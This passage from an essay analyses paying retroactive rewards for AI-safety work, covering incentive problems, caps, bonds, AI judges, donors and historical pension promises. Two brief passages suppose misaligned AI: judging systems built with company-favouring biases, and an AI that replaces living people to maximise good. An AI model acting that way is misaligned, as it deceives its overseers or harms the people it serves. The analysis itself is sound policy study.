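Another argument in the discussion is that if a project gets financed only because a market exists, every ordinary funder has passed it over. That is a bad sign if the funders saw a danger, but a much weaker one if they had never heard of the team, and certificates are supposed to help those teams. Nobody can tell from the price which is the case.

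In the post *being an individual alignment grantmaker*, a cryptocurrency investor described a plan to sell the credit for successful grants. A commenter pointed out that progress in AI consists largely of knowledge and software that anyone can use, which are public goods, so a market that rewards public goods will pay people to speed AI up. The commenter was designing such markets and still expected the current designs to make the alignment problem worse.

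Drescher and two colleagues replied to Ofer and Cotton-Barratt that they had spent June 2021 to March 2022 thinking about little except these dangers. They ran their marketplace on their own server and could delete any certificate. They preferred to trade in things like articles, which have a clear author and a finishing date. They added that anyone with money and a Twitter following could already offer a reward for something reckless, and that long-running prize contests did not seem to cause catastrophes. Drescher also doubted that investors would put much money into a project that no known funder wanted, since they might wait 5 or 20 years and never find a buyer.

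Ofer answered that people who would never arrange such a reward on Twitter might well use a convenient market, and that a successful market could inspire others to launch their own. Other commenters compared certificates with company shares, whose owners also can't lose more than they invested. Governments accept this for companies because too few people would otherwise back new ventures. Someone replied that a start-up usually grows if it does good and stops if it does harm, and that its victims can sue. But a leaked virus or a published recipe for a dangerous AI system can do lasting damage without any further investment.

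Drescher's team was probably right that a small, closely supervised market adds little danger. That doesn't mean a market with enough money to change what AI researchers work on would be as safe, and nobody has run one yet.

### Who gets to save the world?

A reward that comes only after a safe transition can also tempt people to take charge when they should help someone else. Evan Hubinger has considered dividing future wealth partly according to the good people did beforehand, and one of his readers objected with an example. Suppose the head of an AI company must choose between two plans, and everyone dies if the chosen plan fails. Plan A has a 10 per cent chance of success, with the company head saving the world. Plan B has a 15 per cent chance of success, but someone else saves the world.

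Let L be what surviving is worth to the director, and R the reward for having saved the world. Plan A is worth 0.10 × (L + R) to the director and plan B is worth 0.15 × L, so the director gains by choosing A whenever R is more than L/2.

Jones's figure of about $100,000 for avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death implies that a whole life is worth about $10 million. By that measure, a selfish director who was sure of being paid would choose plan A for any reward above $5 million, giving up a third of humanity's chance of survival.

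Few people are that selfish. A director who valued each stranger's life at only one dollar would add about $8 billion to L, and would refuse plan A for any reward below about $4 billion. Self-deception is a more realistic danger. A director who believes that plan A has a 16 per cent chance of success will choose it even without a reward, and hoping for a reward makes that estimate easier to believe.

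Some people race to build powerful AI because they fear that a more careless competitor will otherwise build it first. If the heads of five companies each believe that theirs is the safest, at least four of them are wrong, but a prize for whoever completes the transition safely gives all five another reason to stay in the race. This may not matter much, since they already own shares that could make them enormously rich. Another $10 million would hardly change their plans, though a promised share of the whole future's wealth might.

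### Paying the helper almost as much

Hubinger's reader tentatively suggested a fairly low cap on each person's reward. Someone who saved the world would then get about as much as anyone else in the most helpful 1 per cent.

Suppose the director would receive H for stepping aside and helping under plan B. Plan B is then worth 0.15 × (L + H) to the director, who gains from choosing plan A only if R is more than L/2 + 1.5H. So if the reward for saving the world is never more than 1.5 times the reward for helping, plan B is always better for the director, even one who puts very little value on surviving.

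The cap has to be tighter when survival is likely. The table shows the same five-point difference between the plans at three levels of risk, with L at $10 million.

| Chance of survival, plan A | Chance of survival, plan B | Reward that makes A tempting if the helper gets nothing | Most that the saviour can safely get, compared with the helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | $5 million | 50% more |
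| 50% | 55% | $1 million | 10% more |
| 80% | 85% | $625,000 | 6% more |

The cap works only if judges notice the helper. A director who closed a project so that a safer competitor could finish first would have to show that the project could have succeeded and that closing it made a difference. A low cap also would not cover the largest sacrifices. Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million of equity, so a $1 million reward would not have made up for losing it. A funder could repay proven losses separately and cap only what people receive beyond that.

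### Would the gamble have looked reasonable?

Judges could instead reward each act according to its expected value at the time it was taken. Choosing plan A over plan B lowers the chance of survival by five percentage points, so that choice would earn nothing even if plan A worked.

One of Hubinger's readers favoured something like this but objected that judges would reward reckless gambles as if they had been safe. Whether a method for aligning AI works is more like whether a bridge design is sound than like the roll of a die. Before the design is tested, an engineer may think it has a 20 per cent chance of being sound, but if it is sound, the bridge will stand almost every time it is built. Judges who look back from a world where the bridge stood, and ask how often the same plan would have worked, will therefore get an answer close to 99 per cent.

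To avoid rewarding the people most likely to gamble, the fund's judges have to assess what an engineer's evidence supported and ignore how confident the engineer was. An engineer who was 90 per cent sure deserves no more credit than one who had the same evidence and was 20 per cent sure. The fund couldn't hide the outcome from these judges, because everyone will know how the AI transition ended.

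### Bonds and insurance

A funder could also require everyone in a project to put up a bond, as one commenter on Ofer and Cotton-Barratt's post proposed. They would get it back unless the project turned out to be harmful. In the malaria example, investors expect a profit of $2.75 million and have a 25 per cent chance of causing harm, so a bond of $11 million would cancel their expected profit.

A bond that large would also put off the backers of good projects. If they could earn 20 per cent a year elsewhere, they would give up $2.2 million for every year the money lay idle. The commenter suggested starting with small bonds and raising them until there were few enough harmful projects. That might work for malaria, but trial and error is a bad way to set bonds when an error could mean an AI catastrophe. Another commenter expected investors to move to a rival market that required no bonds, though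 they would gain little if the funders who buy certificates did not buy there.

Insurance would tie up less money. Anyone who wanted to sell a certificate would first buy a policy covering whatever harm a trusted board later found. Insurers would judge the risk before the work began, and the board would assess only the harm that happened. One commenter imagines Bob, whose project has an even chance of saving one person or killing two. If a life is worth $10 million, Bob can expect $5 million from the certificate, but insurance would cost at least $10 million, so he has no reason to go ahead. But Bob has to buy the policy before he starts, and few people plan that early to sell a certificate.

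Neither bonds nor insurance would change the director's choice between plans A and B. If plan A fails, the director will be dead, so losing a bond would leave them no worse off, and no insurer will be left to pay anyone. Bonds also suit investors better than whistleblowers. A foundation can't reasonably ask for a deposit from the researcher with the faulty test, who is already about to lose $500,000.

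A cheaper alternative is to reduce a person's other rewards if they cause harm. Someone who earned $300,000 for a useful project might receive only $100,000 if they also worked on a harmful one. Nobody has to pay anything in advance, but the threat does little to deter someone with only one project.

### Leaving out dangerous work

One commenter thought impact markets had great promise but might have to exclude projects on threats to humanity's survival. That would rule out rewards for helping with the AI transition. The foundation in the running example could use a narrower exclusion, paying for warnings, refusals and safety tests but never for building a more capable AI system, whatever the builder's reasons. The director would then earn nothing extra from plan A but could still earn a reward for helping with plan B.

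Some people who helped would get nothing under this rule, perhaps including the inventors of the training method behind ChatGPT. That seems an acceptable drawback of a large promise, because people who build successful AI systems have other ways to get rich.

Dangerous work of the permitted kinds would still be hard to recognise. A post about alignment may contain an idea that helps people build powerful AI much sooner, without its author realising. A company could also create a danger to collect the reward for removing it, for instance by announcing a reckless release and then cancelling it. Judges could prevent this by comparing the company's conduct with that of an ordinary careful developer, rather than with the plan it had announced.

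### Could anyone be made to pay?

A future payer who cared only about good incentives would punish harm as well as reward good. Hubinger's reader saw no way for such a payer to avoid creating some kind of hell after the transition for people who had been reckless with AI.

Another reader replied with a principle from a story by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky: nobody should work out how to make things as bad as possible for someone else, or think about how much something would hurt them, except to avoid doing it. The reader suggested a gentler penalty. Everyone would start with an equal share of influence over the future, and those who endangered the world would lose part of theirs. A share could approach zero but never become negative. For example, someone whose actions led to everyone's death in two thirds of possible futures would keep a third of their share.

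This gives the payer something to take away without threatening anyone with harm, but the deduction may be too small to matter. Suppose a rich society gives each living person $4 million. If the director chooses plan A, the world loses 5 per cent of its possible futures, so the director's share falls by $200,000. The reward needed to make plan A tempting rises only from $5 million to $5.2 million.

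The first reader also doubted that judges would apply the deduction. If plan A works, judges are likely to conclude, as with the bridge, that it would have worked in nearly every possible future, so the director endangered almost nobody. Harsher penalties would not fix this, and they would give researchers a strong reason to hide their mistakes when other developers most need to hear about them. A payer would do better to give reckless people no reward, without reducing their basic share.

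### Ordinary cheating

Most people who gamed the promise would not endanger the world. After a near miss, a dozen employees may say they warned the manager. A few will be lying, and others will honestly overrate their own part. If ten of them each claim a third of the credit, their claims add up to more than three times the reward.

People could also try many risky projects and tell the judges only about those that worked. A fund could prevent this by rewarding only research that people registered before starting. It couldn't do the same for conduct, because people don't register refusals in advance.

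Rewards can discourage people from working together on ideas. Someone who expects payment for a discovery has less reason to share it with colleagues, and colleagues who expect no share of the credit have less reason to help improve it. Paying more when more harm is prevented can even encourage people to keep a danger secret while it grows. Suppose reporting a software flaw in January would prevent $10 million of damage, and reporting it in June, after more companies have installed the software, would prevent $100 million. If the reward is 1 per cent of the damage prevented, waiting raises it from $100,000 to $1 million. Even with a 50 per cent chance that someone else reports the flaw first, the expected reward for waiting is five times the reward for reporting in January. A fund would need to reduce rewards when people delay reporting, as the SEC does.

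Astral Codex Ten warns that fixed prices encourage people to do the minimum. If a funder pays $500 for each person who learns to think more rationally, a selfish teacher will teach each of them as little as possible. Rewarding conduct tempts people to do whatever the judges are most likely to notice. Suppose the researcher thinks that a private word with the manager has a 70 per cent chance of stopping the release, and that a public resignation has a 50 per cent chance. Suppose also that judges would recognise a successful resignation half the time, but a successful private word only one time in twenty. Assuming the foundation can and does pay, its $10 million promise gives the researcher an expected $2.5 million for resigning and only $350,000 for the private word, even though the private word is more likely to stop the release.

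The foundation could reduce this bias by paying more to people who first tried to solve the problem inside the company. It would have to allow for cases where raising the problem internally would only have prompted managers to hide the evidence.

### Winning over the judges

Once investors stand to gain millions from a foundation's decisions, they have a reason to seek influence over it. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compares the worst case to the American military and its suppliers, who can't offer bribes but find many softer ways to sway decisions. He had trouble imagining this at the large foundations of 2022, but worried that investors would have a lasting incentive to change them. Lobbying that raises the chance of winning by five percentage points would be worth up to $10 million for a $200 million award, but only $500 for a $10,000 prize.

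People who design a reward may also hope to win it. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt warned that the founders of an impact market might expect to sell the credit for founding it if it succeeded, but lose nothing if it did harm. They wanted funders to pay for such work only in advance. Drescher's team promised never to enter its own certificates in a contest it was judging. A foundation that promises rewards for the AI transition could likewise exclude its staff, advisers and anyone who helped write the rules from receiving them.

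AI judges would give developers another way to influence the result. Under the 2025 proposal for medical prizes, three to five of the most respected AI systems would divide the money. Its author admits that AI companies might build in biases about who should get it, though this would be hard at first because nobody yet knows what the judging systems will be like. The author suggests choosing the judges partly at random.

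Choosing the AI judges at random would help if each company's system favoured only that company. With ten eligible systems and a panel of five, a company would have an even chance of getting its system onto the panel, and if it did, it would control one vote in five. But the companies would all like the judges to decide that building powerful AI quickly was a service to humanity and that people who delayed it did harm. If all ten systems lean that way, every panel will too. The fund would need judges trained by someone else, or people with the power to overrule the AI systems.

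### Small prizes and vast promises

Even a small prize has most of the usual problems. People competing for a Corrigibility Research Fund prize could exaggerate their part in a joint paper or keep useful ideas from colleagues. But a few thousand dollars won't pay for much lobbying, and Harms can correct an oversight in the next round. Judges who award a prize within months can also remember how risky the work looked.

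A small prize has the same flaw of rewarding good outcomes without penalizing bad ones, since Harms can't fine anyone for harmful research. At that scale, it might tempt someone to publish a clever idea they should have kept to themselves, but it would hardly finance a dangerous laboratory or persuade the head of an AI company to stay in a race.

The temptations grow with the size of the reward and with people's confidence of receiving it. With the earlier figures, the foundation's $10 million promise is worth an average of $1.5 million at the time of payment if the world survives. That is too little to make the selfish director choose plan A when the odds of survival are 10 and 15 per cent. If the chances that the foundation can pay, that it does pay and that judges recognise the deed all rose to 90 per cent, the promise would be worth about $7.3 million, which would be enough. A funder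 should therefore settle the caps and exclusions before it makes a large promise easier to believe.

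## Who would pay, and how much?

A real version of the imaginary foundation's $10 million promise to the researcher could come from donors who have made fortunes from AI, governments that collect more tax because of it, or a future civilisation grateful to have survived. The donors already have the money, or shares they can soon sell. Governments will have the extra revenue only if AI speeds up economic growth, and the future civilisation doesn't exist yet.

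### Donors enriched by AI

Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, went public on 19 November 2026 at a value of about $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares. About half of its employees also donate shares, and the company matches each one with one or three of its own. In October it announced a separate fund for the public benefit, with 5 per cent of the company. The Anthropic figures below come from *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), adjusted to the share price of 23 November. The OpenAI figure is for the end of 2025 and comes from a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

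| Source | Value | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion | Nearly all of it is a stake in OpenAI |
| Anthropic's founders | $118 billion | The founders can change their minds |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | Anthropic has announced no timetable for giving |
| Anthropic's staff, with the company's match | $70 billion | Many staff can't give most of their shares before spring 2027 |

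This comes to more than $400 billion on paper. A thousand rewards of $10 million each would use about 2 per cent of it. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) cites an estimate that the rising value of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving.

Donors have given away little of this money so far. The OpenAI Foundation granted about $41 million in 2025, or $1 for every $4,000 it held at the end of the year. The comparison is a little unfair, because the foundation started the year with only $14 million. According to a Chinese news item, 钛媒体's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, the foundation has approved $1 billion in grants over the past eight months and paid out several hundred million.

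The OpenAI Foundation lists curing diseases and reducing AI's risks among its priorities. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) mentions large gifts to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people, perhaps workers whose jobs AI has affected. Either organization's aims could include rewards for past safety work. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not yet said who would oversee its fund or receive the money.

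A safety researcher might hesitate to accept a reward from people at an AI company because it could damage their reputation. OscarD suggests that such donors endow a prize with clear criteria and let independent outsiders judge it, which would reduce the damage but not remove it. The donor's interests could also conflict with the purpose of the reward. Olson notes in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (2026) that the OpenAI Foundation can appoint OpenAI's board. If the foundation rewarded someone for resigning from OpenAI, it would be paying them to defy a company it controls. A resignation that delays a release may also lower the price of the shares funding the reward. Donors could avoid that by selling some shares now and spreading the money across other investments.

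### Investing now and paying later

Donors who expect AI shares to keep rising have a reason not to sell. The pledge by Anthropic's founders to give away 80 per cent of their wealth has already grown a great deal. In January 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that each founder was worth about $3.7 billion, which made the pledge worth about $21 billion. That estimate was already somewhat out of date, because it left out talks that valued the company at nearly twice as much. By October the pledge was worth nearly $80 billion, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026), and in November it was worth $112 billion at the price Anthropic set for its new shares.

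Suppose a donor has $10 million in AI shares, and a year of a researcher's work costs $200,000. A grant today would pay for 50 years of work. The donor could instead promise to sell the shares in three years and pay the researchers then. If the researchers want 10 per cent a year for waiting, each year of work will cost about $266,000. If the shares double in the meantime, the donor can pay for 75 years of work, 50 per cent more than the grant would fund.

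The researchers have to decide before anyone knows how the share price will change. If it is as likely to halve as to double, the donor will have $12.5 million on average, enough for only 47 years of work. People who dislike risk would want even more to wait, so the donor would do better to make the grant.

Many researchers can't work unpaid for three years, whatever they are promised afterward. The donor could instead wait, sell the shares once they have doubled, and pay for 100 years of work starting then, but this beats the grant only if each year of later work is more than half as useful as a year of work now. A safety test that is ready three years after the release it was meant for may be useless. AI shares will probably rise fastest if AI improves quickly, so the donor may have the most money in the futures where it comes too late to help.

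Waiting makes more sense for money the donor intends to pay out as prizes anyway, as long as grants keep researchers at work until then. OscarD adds that advanced AI systems may later be able to do much of the judging, which would save the time of experts who are scarce now.

### Governments with a windfall

The 2025 proposal for medical prizes would commit 1 per cent of any windfall in US government revenue until 2040. A windfall means revenue clearly above what past growth would have produced. In the proposal's example, revenue starts growing by 15 per cent a year in 2028 and reaches about $16.5 trillion in 2032, compared with $6.2 trillion on the old trend. Only $6 trillion of the difference counts as a windfall, to leave a wide margin for ordinary good years, so that year's prize fund is $60 billion.

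That figure looks too high even if growth is this fast. At 15 per cent a year, revenue doubles in five years. Revenue in 2027 would presumably be below the $6.2 trillion that the old trend reaches in 2032, so it could grow to at most about $12.5 trillion by 2032. With the same $4.3 trillion margin, the windfall would be at most $2 trillion and the fund at most $20 billion.

The judges would divide each year's fund according to healthy years of life saved, counting a year in poor health as less than a full one. In another of the author's examples, the fund for 2031 rewards work done in 2025, and the fund for 2032 rewards work done in 2025 and 2026. If the judges decided that work from those two years had saved 20 million healthy years, a $20 billion fund would pay $1,000 for each, or $500 if they decided on 40 million. Companies would have to invest without knowing how much they would receive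 per healthy year, whereas Gavi told vaccine makers in advance how much it would add to the price of each dose.

The author hopes that investors who already expect an AI boom would finance the work in the meantime. For instance, they might sell healthy meals below cost or pay to distribute a malaria vaccine faster. The author expects little opposition in Congress because the promise is conditional, but also little enthusiasm, because politicians who don't expect a windfall have no reason to spend time on the idea. A foundation could make a similar promise without Congress. The author's example is Bill Gates promising 10 per cent of any windfall profits from his foundation's investments.

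### Paying for safety instead of health

In principle, the same fund could reward people for making an AI catastrophe less likely. If eight billion people have an average of 40 healthy years ahead of them, lowering the chance that everyone dies by one in a million saves an expected 320,000 healthy years. Lowering it by one percentage point saves 3.2 billion, 160 times the 20 million in the medical example. Safety work would then take more than 99 per cent of a shared fund and medical companies would stop competing for it, so safety would need a separate fund.

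Its judges would also find results much harder to measure. If they couldn't tell whether someone had lowered the risk by a percentage point or a tenth of one, they wouldn't know whether to pay that person $1 billion or $100 million.

If a windfall funds the rewards, people who make AI safer by slowing it down would shrink the fund meant to reward them, because the windfall depends on how quickly AI enriches the economy. For example, if a warning persuaded governments to delay a dangerous technology by three years, the 2032 windfall might disappear, and some of the later revenue might arrive after the scheme had ended. Congress could avoid this by promising a fixed sum and using the windfall only to decide when to pay it.

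The medical proposal also leaves out some of the people who might help most. Its author wanted to reward legislators and drug regulators who speed up a cure, but worried that conflict-of-interest rules would forbid it. The same rules could exclude a government inspector who finds a fault in a safety test, or a diplomat who negotiates a limit on training.

### One per cent of everything

A future civilisation could pay far more than any donor or government today. The AI safety researcher Thomas Kwa would take the prospect more seriously if an AI company, a country or anyone else likely to control much of the future had ever mentioned a generous rate. His benchmark is one hundred-millionth of all the resources humanity could ever reach, including those in distant galaxies, for averting each "microdoom", a one-in-a-million chance of doom.

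Going from certain doom to complete safety would avert a million microdooms, so the whole bill would be

1,000,000 × 1/100,000,000 = 1/100

or 1 per cent of everything. If the risk was 20 per cent to begin with and people removed all of it, the bill would be 0.2 per cent. The total stays within these limits only if judges divide the credit so that the shares add up, as Shapley values do.

Each reward would still be enormous. World output is now more than $110 trillion a year, and a hundred-millionth of that is a little over $1 million a year. If humanity settled only the Milky Way, which has at least 100 billion stars, the reward for averting one microdoom would be at least 1,000 stars.

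### What would still be worth having?

Most people would run out of things to want long before they had 1,000 stars, so it's hard to imagine why anyone would work harder for 1,000 than for ten.

A common way to allow for this is to assume that each doubling of a person's wealth is worth the same to them. Suppose the researcher who found the faulty test has $2 million and would lose $500,000 by resigning, and that after a good transition, society brings everyone up to at least $4 million. The researcher has a 10.5 per cent chance of receiving the reward, as in the earlier example. Ignoring the delay, a $4.8 million reward would make up for the average loss in dollars, but the researcher would need about $58 million to feel as well off on average. If society brings everyone up to $40 million, the reward needed rises to about $580 million.

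A promise of a fixed sum therefore loses much of its appeal if the transition makes everyone rich. A promised share of total wealth would keep more of its appeal, but even the doubling rule may be too optimistic. Someone who can already afford any house, journey or medical treatment may not care about doubling their wealth again.

Many people would value an extra century of healthy life above any sum of money. But a rich society would presumably offer life-extending treatment to everyone, and withholding it from people who hadn't helped would be cruel. A longer life could therefore work as a reward only for a few years, while the treatment was still scarce.

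Status stays scarce no matter how rich people become, because only a few can be among the most admired. It also costs the payer very little, and the medals for farm machinery seem to have worked better than cash. Kwa thinks people in AI safety could plausibly win as many prizes as campaigners for nuclear disarmament have, but he isn't sure he will care about the kind of status those prizes bring.

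A say over the future would appeal most to people whose aims go beyond their own comfort. Someone who wants to end animal suffering, or to build cities around a thousand stars, can always use more resources and may be willing to sacrifice a lot now to get them. But how they used the reward would affect everyone else.

### Four ways to divide the future

Evan Hubinger has compared four ways of dividing resources after a good transition, looking at both the future each would create and the behaviour it would encourage today.

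| Who or what gets the resources | What this encourages now | Hubinger's main worry |
|---|---|---|
| People who already control resources, including AI systems | Gaining control of AI instead of making it safe | The owners may use them badly |
| Everyone alive, equally | Spreading one's ideals and creating more people who share them | People alive now would rule over everyone born later |
| Whatever does the most good | Nothing in particular | People alive now may not agree to it |
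| People who did good in the past | Helping the transition go well | People who did good once may not do it again |

Hubinger would rather ask a trustworthy superintelligent AI than rely on any of these. Of the four, he prefers to combine doing the most good with rewarding past contribution. Sending all the resources wherever they did the most good would use them well, but it would give nobody a selfish reason to behave better today. Setting some aside for past contributors would give people that reason.

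One of his readers defended equal shares and saw nothing wrong with people alive today using the future for their own purposes. The reader argued that anyone who thinks resources should go wherever they create the most happiness can give away their own share, but has no right to spend other people's. If they try, the others have reason to stop cooperating with them. The reader also thought the transition would come too soon for anyone to gain much by having more children.

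Someone else replied that if you didn't know whether you would be born early or late, you wouldn't want the early people to get everything. The first reader rejected this test because people born later may differ from people today in important ways. The first reader also saw no need to agree beforehand, since an AI acting on their behalf would find and act on any sound argument for giving future people more.

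The case for equal shares is strong when it defends what people already have, but weaker when it is used to claim galaxies that nobody has reached, because the people who eventually live there will have at least as much interest in them.

Another reader saw a danger in giving everything to whatever does the most good. An AI following that rule might decide that the matter in people alive today could be put to better use, and replace them with something happier. Anyone who expected this would have a selfish reason to stop it. Guaranteeing everyone alive a basic share would remove much of the fear while using only a small fraction of the resources. Dividing 1 per cent of the Milky Way's stars equally would provide at least one star for every eight people.

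Rewarding past contribution is unfair in a different way, because people have very unequal chances to contribute. An engineer at a leading AI company may be able to stop a dangerous release, partly because the company created the danger. A farmer in Malawi never gets that chance. A basic share protects the farmer from getting nothing, but doesn't make the competition for extra rewards fairer.

### When merit becomes power

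A permanent reward could give a few people power long after the reason for the reward has passed. Someone who prevented a catastrophe in 2028 may have terrible ideas about how to govern in 2128. The heads of AI companies might also claim to have contributed the most, and they would get the reward on top of the shares they already own.

Capping the total would prevent most of this. Suppose 10,000 people divide 1 per cent of all resources as a reward, and the world's eight billion people divide the rest equally. Each of the 10,000 would have about 8,000 times as much as an ordinary person, but together they would control only 1 per cent of resources. A cap on each person's reward would stop one recipient from taking most of that 1 per cent, and would also discourage reckless gambles.

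The fund could probably be much smaller than Kwa's 1 per cent. A fund a tenth of that size would still leave each winner with 800 times as much as an ordinary person. Under the doubling rule, this would give them about three quarters of the benefit of the larger reward.

Even a 1 per cent share would become half of all wealth in about 230 years if the winners reinvested everything and their wealth grew 2 per cent a year faster than everyone else's. Limits on inheritance wouldn't prevent this if people lived for centuries. The payer could instead let winners spend their reward but not invest it, or take back whatever remained after a fixed time. It could also deny them extra votes. These limits would most deter people who want lasting power, but they are also the most dangerous people to give it to.

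## Why would anyone believe the promise?

A payer with enough money may still decide to keep it. The foundation chooses whether to pay after the researcher has resigned over the faulty test, when paying can't make the resignation any more useful. Suppose the resignation is worth $50 million to the foundation and costs the researcher $500,000, and the promised reward is $10 million.

| Outcome | Foundation's gain | Researcher's gain |
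|---|---|---|
| The researcher keeps quiet | $0 | $0 |
| The researcher resigns and the foundation pays | $40 million | $9.5 million |
| The researcher resigns and the foundation doesn't pay | $50 million | −$500,000 |

Both would rather have the second outcome than the first. But after the resignation the foundation can only choose between the second and the third, and it is $10 million better off if it doesn't pay. A researcher who expects this keeps quiet. The foundation then loses $40 million because nobody believes its promise, even though the promise may have been sincere.

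Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that a promise worth making today may not be worth keeping once people have done what it was meant to encourage. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, who later won the Nobel prize in economics partly for this work, analysed it in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). One of their examples is a government that announces it will never build dams on a flood plain, to keep people from building houses there. People know that the government will protect their houses once they exist, so they build anyway. Patents have the same problem. Once an invention exists, the public would gain if anyone could copy it, but a government that cancelled patents would soon see few new inventions. Kydland and Prescott concluded that governments should follow rules that are slow and difficult to change.

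The people who run real foundations often keep their word because they are honest or want others to trust them in the future. For the researcher to rely on the promise, breaking it has to be worse for the foundation than losing $10 million, whether the harm is to its finances, its reputation or its leaders' consciences.

A willing payer can also run out of money, or the people who made the promise can leave. If there is a 5 per cent chance each year that new leaders take over and abandon the promise, it has about a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten years, however honest the first leaders were.

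### Half-pay for life

During the American War of Independence, George Washington's officers were resigning because they couldn't support their families on their pay (Graves 2017, *Pension Acts*). The Continental Congress had already offered half-pay for seven years after the war to officers who stayed until the end, and on 21 October 1780 it raised this to half-pay for life. Washington later wrote that the promise had perhaps kept the army from falling apart, though when he wrote this he was pressing Congress to pay the officers.

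In March 1783, with the war nearly over and the officers growing restless, the Continental Congress replaced their pension of half-pay for life with five years' full pay, in cash or in certificates that earned 6 per cent interest. The officers of each state had to accept or refuse as a group. The exchange was tolerable on paper. At 6 per cent interest, an officer had to live about another 16 years before the pension was worth more than five years' full pay. For an officer with 30 years left to live, the new offer was worth about 73 per cent of the old one.

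The much larger loss came afterwards. Congress couldn't levy taxes, and it lacked the funds to pay either the principal or the interest (rmartin, 2010, *What does commutation mean?*). Some of the states that could have supplied the money didn't want to. The Massachusetts legislature complained that the grant would enrich a few citizens at the expense of the rest, and refused to approve an import duty that Congress needed to pay its debts. Two thirds of Connecticut's towns sent delegates to a convention against the payments. Certificates fell to about 12.5 cents on the dollar, and many officers had to sell. An officer who sold at that price got seven and a half months' pay in place of half-pay for life.

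By 1790 a new federal government could levy taxes, and it decided to honour the certificates. Most public debt certificates now belonged to people who had bought them from the original holders. In the *First Report on Public Credit*, Treasury secretary Alexander Hamilton objected to treating the two groups differently. James Madison wanted to pay buyers the highest price at which the certificates had traded and give the original holders the rest, according to the First Federal Congress Project's *Funding the National Debt*. If that price was 50 cents on the dollar, the buyer and the original holder of a $1,000 certificate would each have received $500.

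Madison argued that the value of the officers' service "has never been really paid to them" (NC State, *Excerpts on Public Credit*, 2021). William Smith of South Carolina replied that Congress had itself invited people to buy the certificates and couldn't now punish them for it (*Domestic Debt*). The House rejected Madison's plan by 36 votes to 13. The final terms paid 6 per cent interest on two thirds of the principal at once and on the other third starting after ten years, which made a certificate worth about 85 cents on the dollar. A buyer who had paid 12.5 cents got back nearly seven times that, before counting the unpaid interest.

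Madison's defeat is a good precedent for a market in impact certificates. If a funder could decide at the end to pay the people who did the work instead of the investors who hold the certificates, investors would pay those people less, or nothing, at the start. But full payment in 1790 came too late for the officers who had sold when hardly anyone expected to be paid in full. A retroactive reward therefore has to be believable while the person who earned it still holds the claim.

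In 1828 the U.S. Congress returned to the matter and passed *An Act for the relief of certain surviving officers and soldiers*, which gave surviving officers full pay for life, up to a captain's pay, and barred them from transferring it. By the end of that year, 45 years after the war, about 850 people had qualified, some of them ordinary soldiers. The original promise had covered 2,480 officers.

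### A bonus payable in 1945

Veterans of the First World War had to wait too, but the government paid them early. In 1924 Congress voted them a bonus to make up for the low pay of wartime service. According to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, veterans owed more than $50 received the excess as a certificate payable in 20 years. The government issued more than 3.6 million certificates with a total face value of $3.64 billion. Because Congress created the bonus after the war, it can't have influenced how anyone fought, so it is evidence only of whether a government keeps a promise with a distant date.

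When the Depression came, many veterans needed the money at once. Congress let them borrow up to half the face value, and in 1932 about 17,000 of them went to Washington to demand the rest. The House agreed, but the Senate refused. Police shot and killed two veterans, and the army drove the others out with tear gas and burned their camp or let it burn. Four years later Congress overrode President Roosevelt's veto and paid nine years early. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Payment of Adjusted-Service Certificates*, veterans received the face value in bonds that they could cash immediately, and Congress cancelled the interest on their loans after September 1931.

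These veterans had a government to pay them that could tax and borrow, and there were millions of them who could vote, as could their families. The people who help most with the AI transition may number only a few thousand, and no politician would lose an election by forgetting them, so they would need a claim that a court or a trustee could enforce.

### Recent promises in AI

FTX's Future Fund lost its money before it could award the prizes in its 2022 contest on the future of AI. The contest was due to close on 23 December, but the fund's whole team resigned on 10 November. Their resignation letter, quoted in Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022), said there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". Nick Beckstead, one of those who had resigned, then added a note to the contest announcement saying that payment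 now seemed very unlikely. One would-be entrant had already spent a couple of weeks on research and had planned to spend five more. Another foundation, Open Philanthropy, soon announced its own contest on the subject, so some of this work might still win a prize.

The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* reported that even some people the Future Fund had already paid feared having to return the money to FTX's creditors. A prize fund can face the same risk if its donor was already insolvent when it made the gift, or had taken the money from customers.

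Anthropic gave up a different kind of promise when it was far from bankrupt. In 2023 it promised to pause developing more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the dangers. In February 2026 it revised its safety policy and dropped the commitment to pause on its own. Anthropic argued that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also said that some of the strongest protections would need action by governments or the whole industry. It offered published safety goals and regular risk reports instead.

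Anthropic may be right about the effect of pausing alone. But the promise to pause was easy to make while a pause was a distant possibility, and the company could rewrite it when a pause came closer because no outsider could hold it to the old text. A promise to pay safety researchers should be easier to keep, since paying them doesn't let a competitor overtake, but someone other than the payer would still need to enforce it.

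OpenAI changed a promise about who would receive its profits. In 2019 it told its first investors that they could earn at most 100 times their investment, and that anything beyond the limits on investors' returns would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. In October 2025 it replaced this arrangement with ordinary shares, of which the nonprofit received about 26 per cent. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had said that the cap made sense when it looked as if one company might dominate AI, but not in a world with many strong competitors.

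Suppose the old caps would have let investors and staff take at most $1 trillion in total. If OpenAI were worth exactly $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps, and now it would have $260 billion. If OpenAI were worth $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the caps, and now it would have only $2.6 trillion. The nonprofit also has a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which narrows the gap by an amount OpenAI hasn't disclosed. The new arrangement is better for charity in ordinary futures but probably worse in extreme ones, and people hope the rewards for a safe transition would come from the extreme ones.

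### Ways to bind a payer

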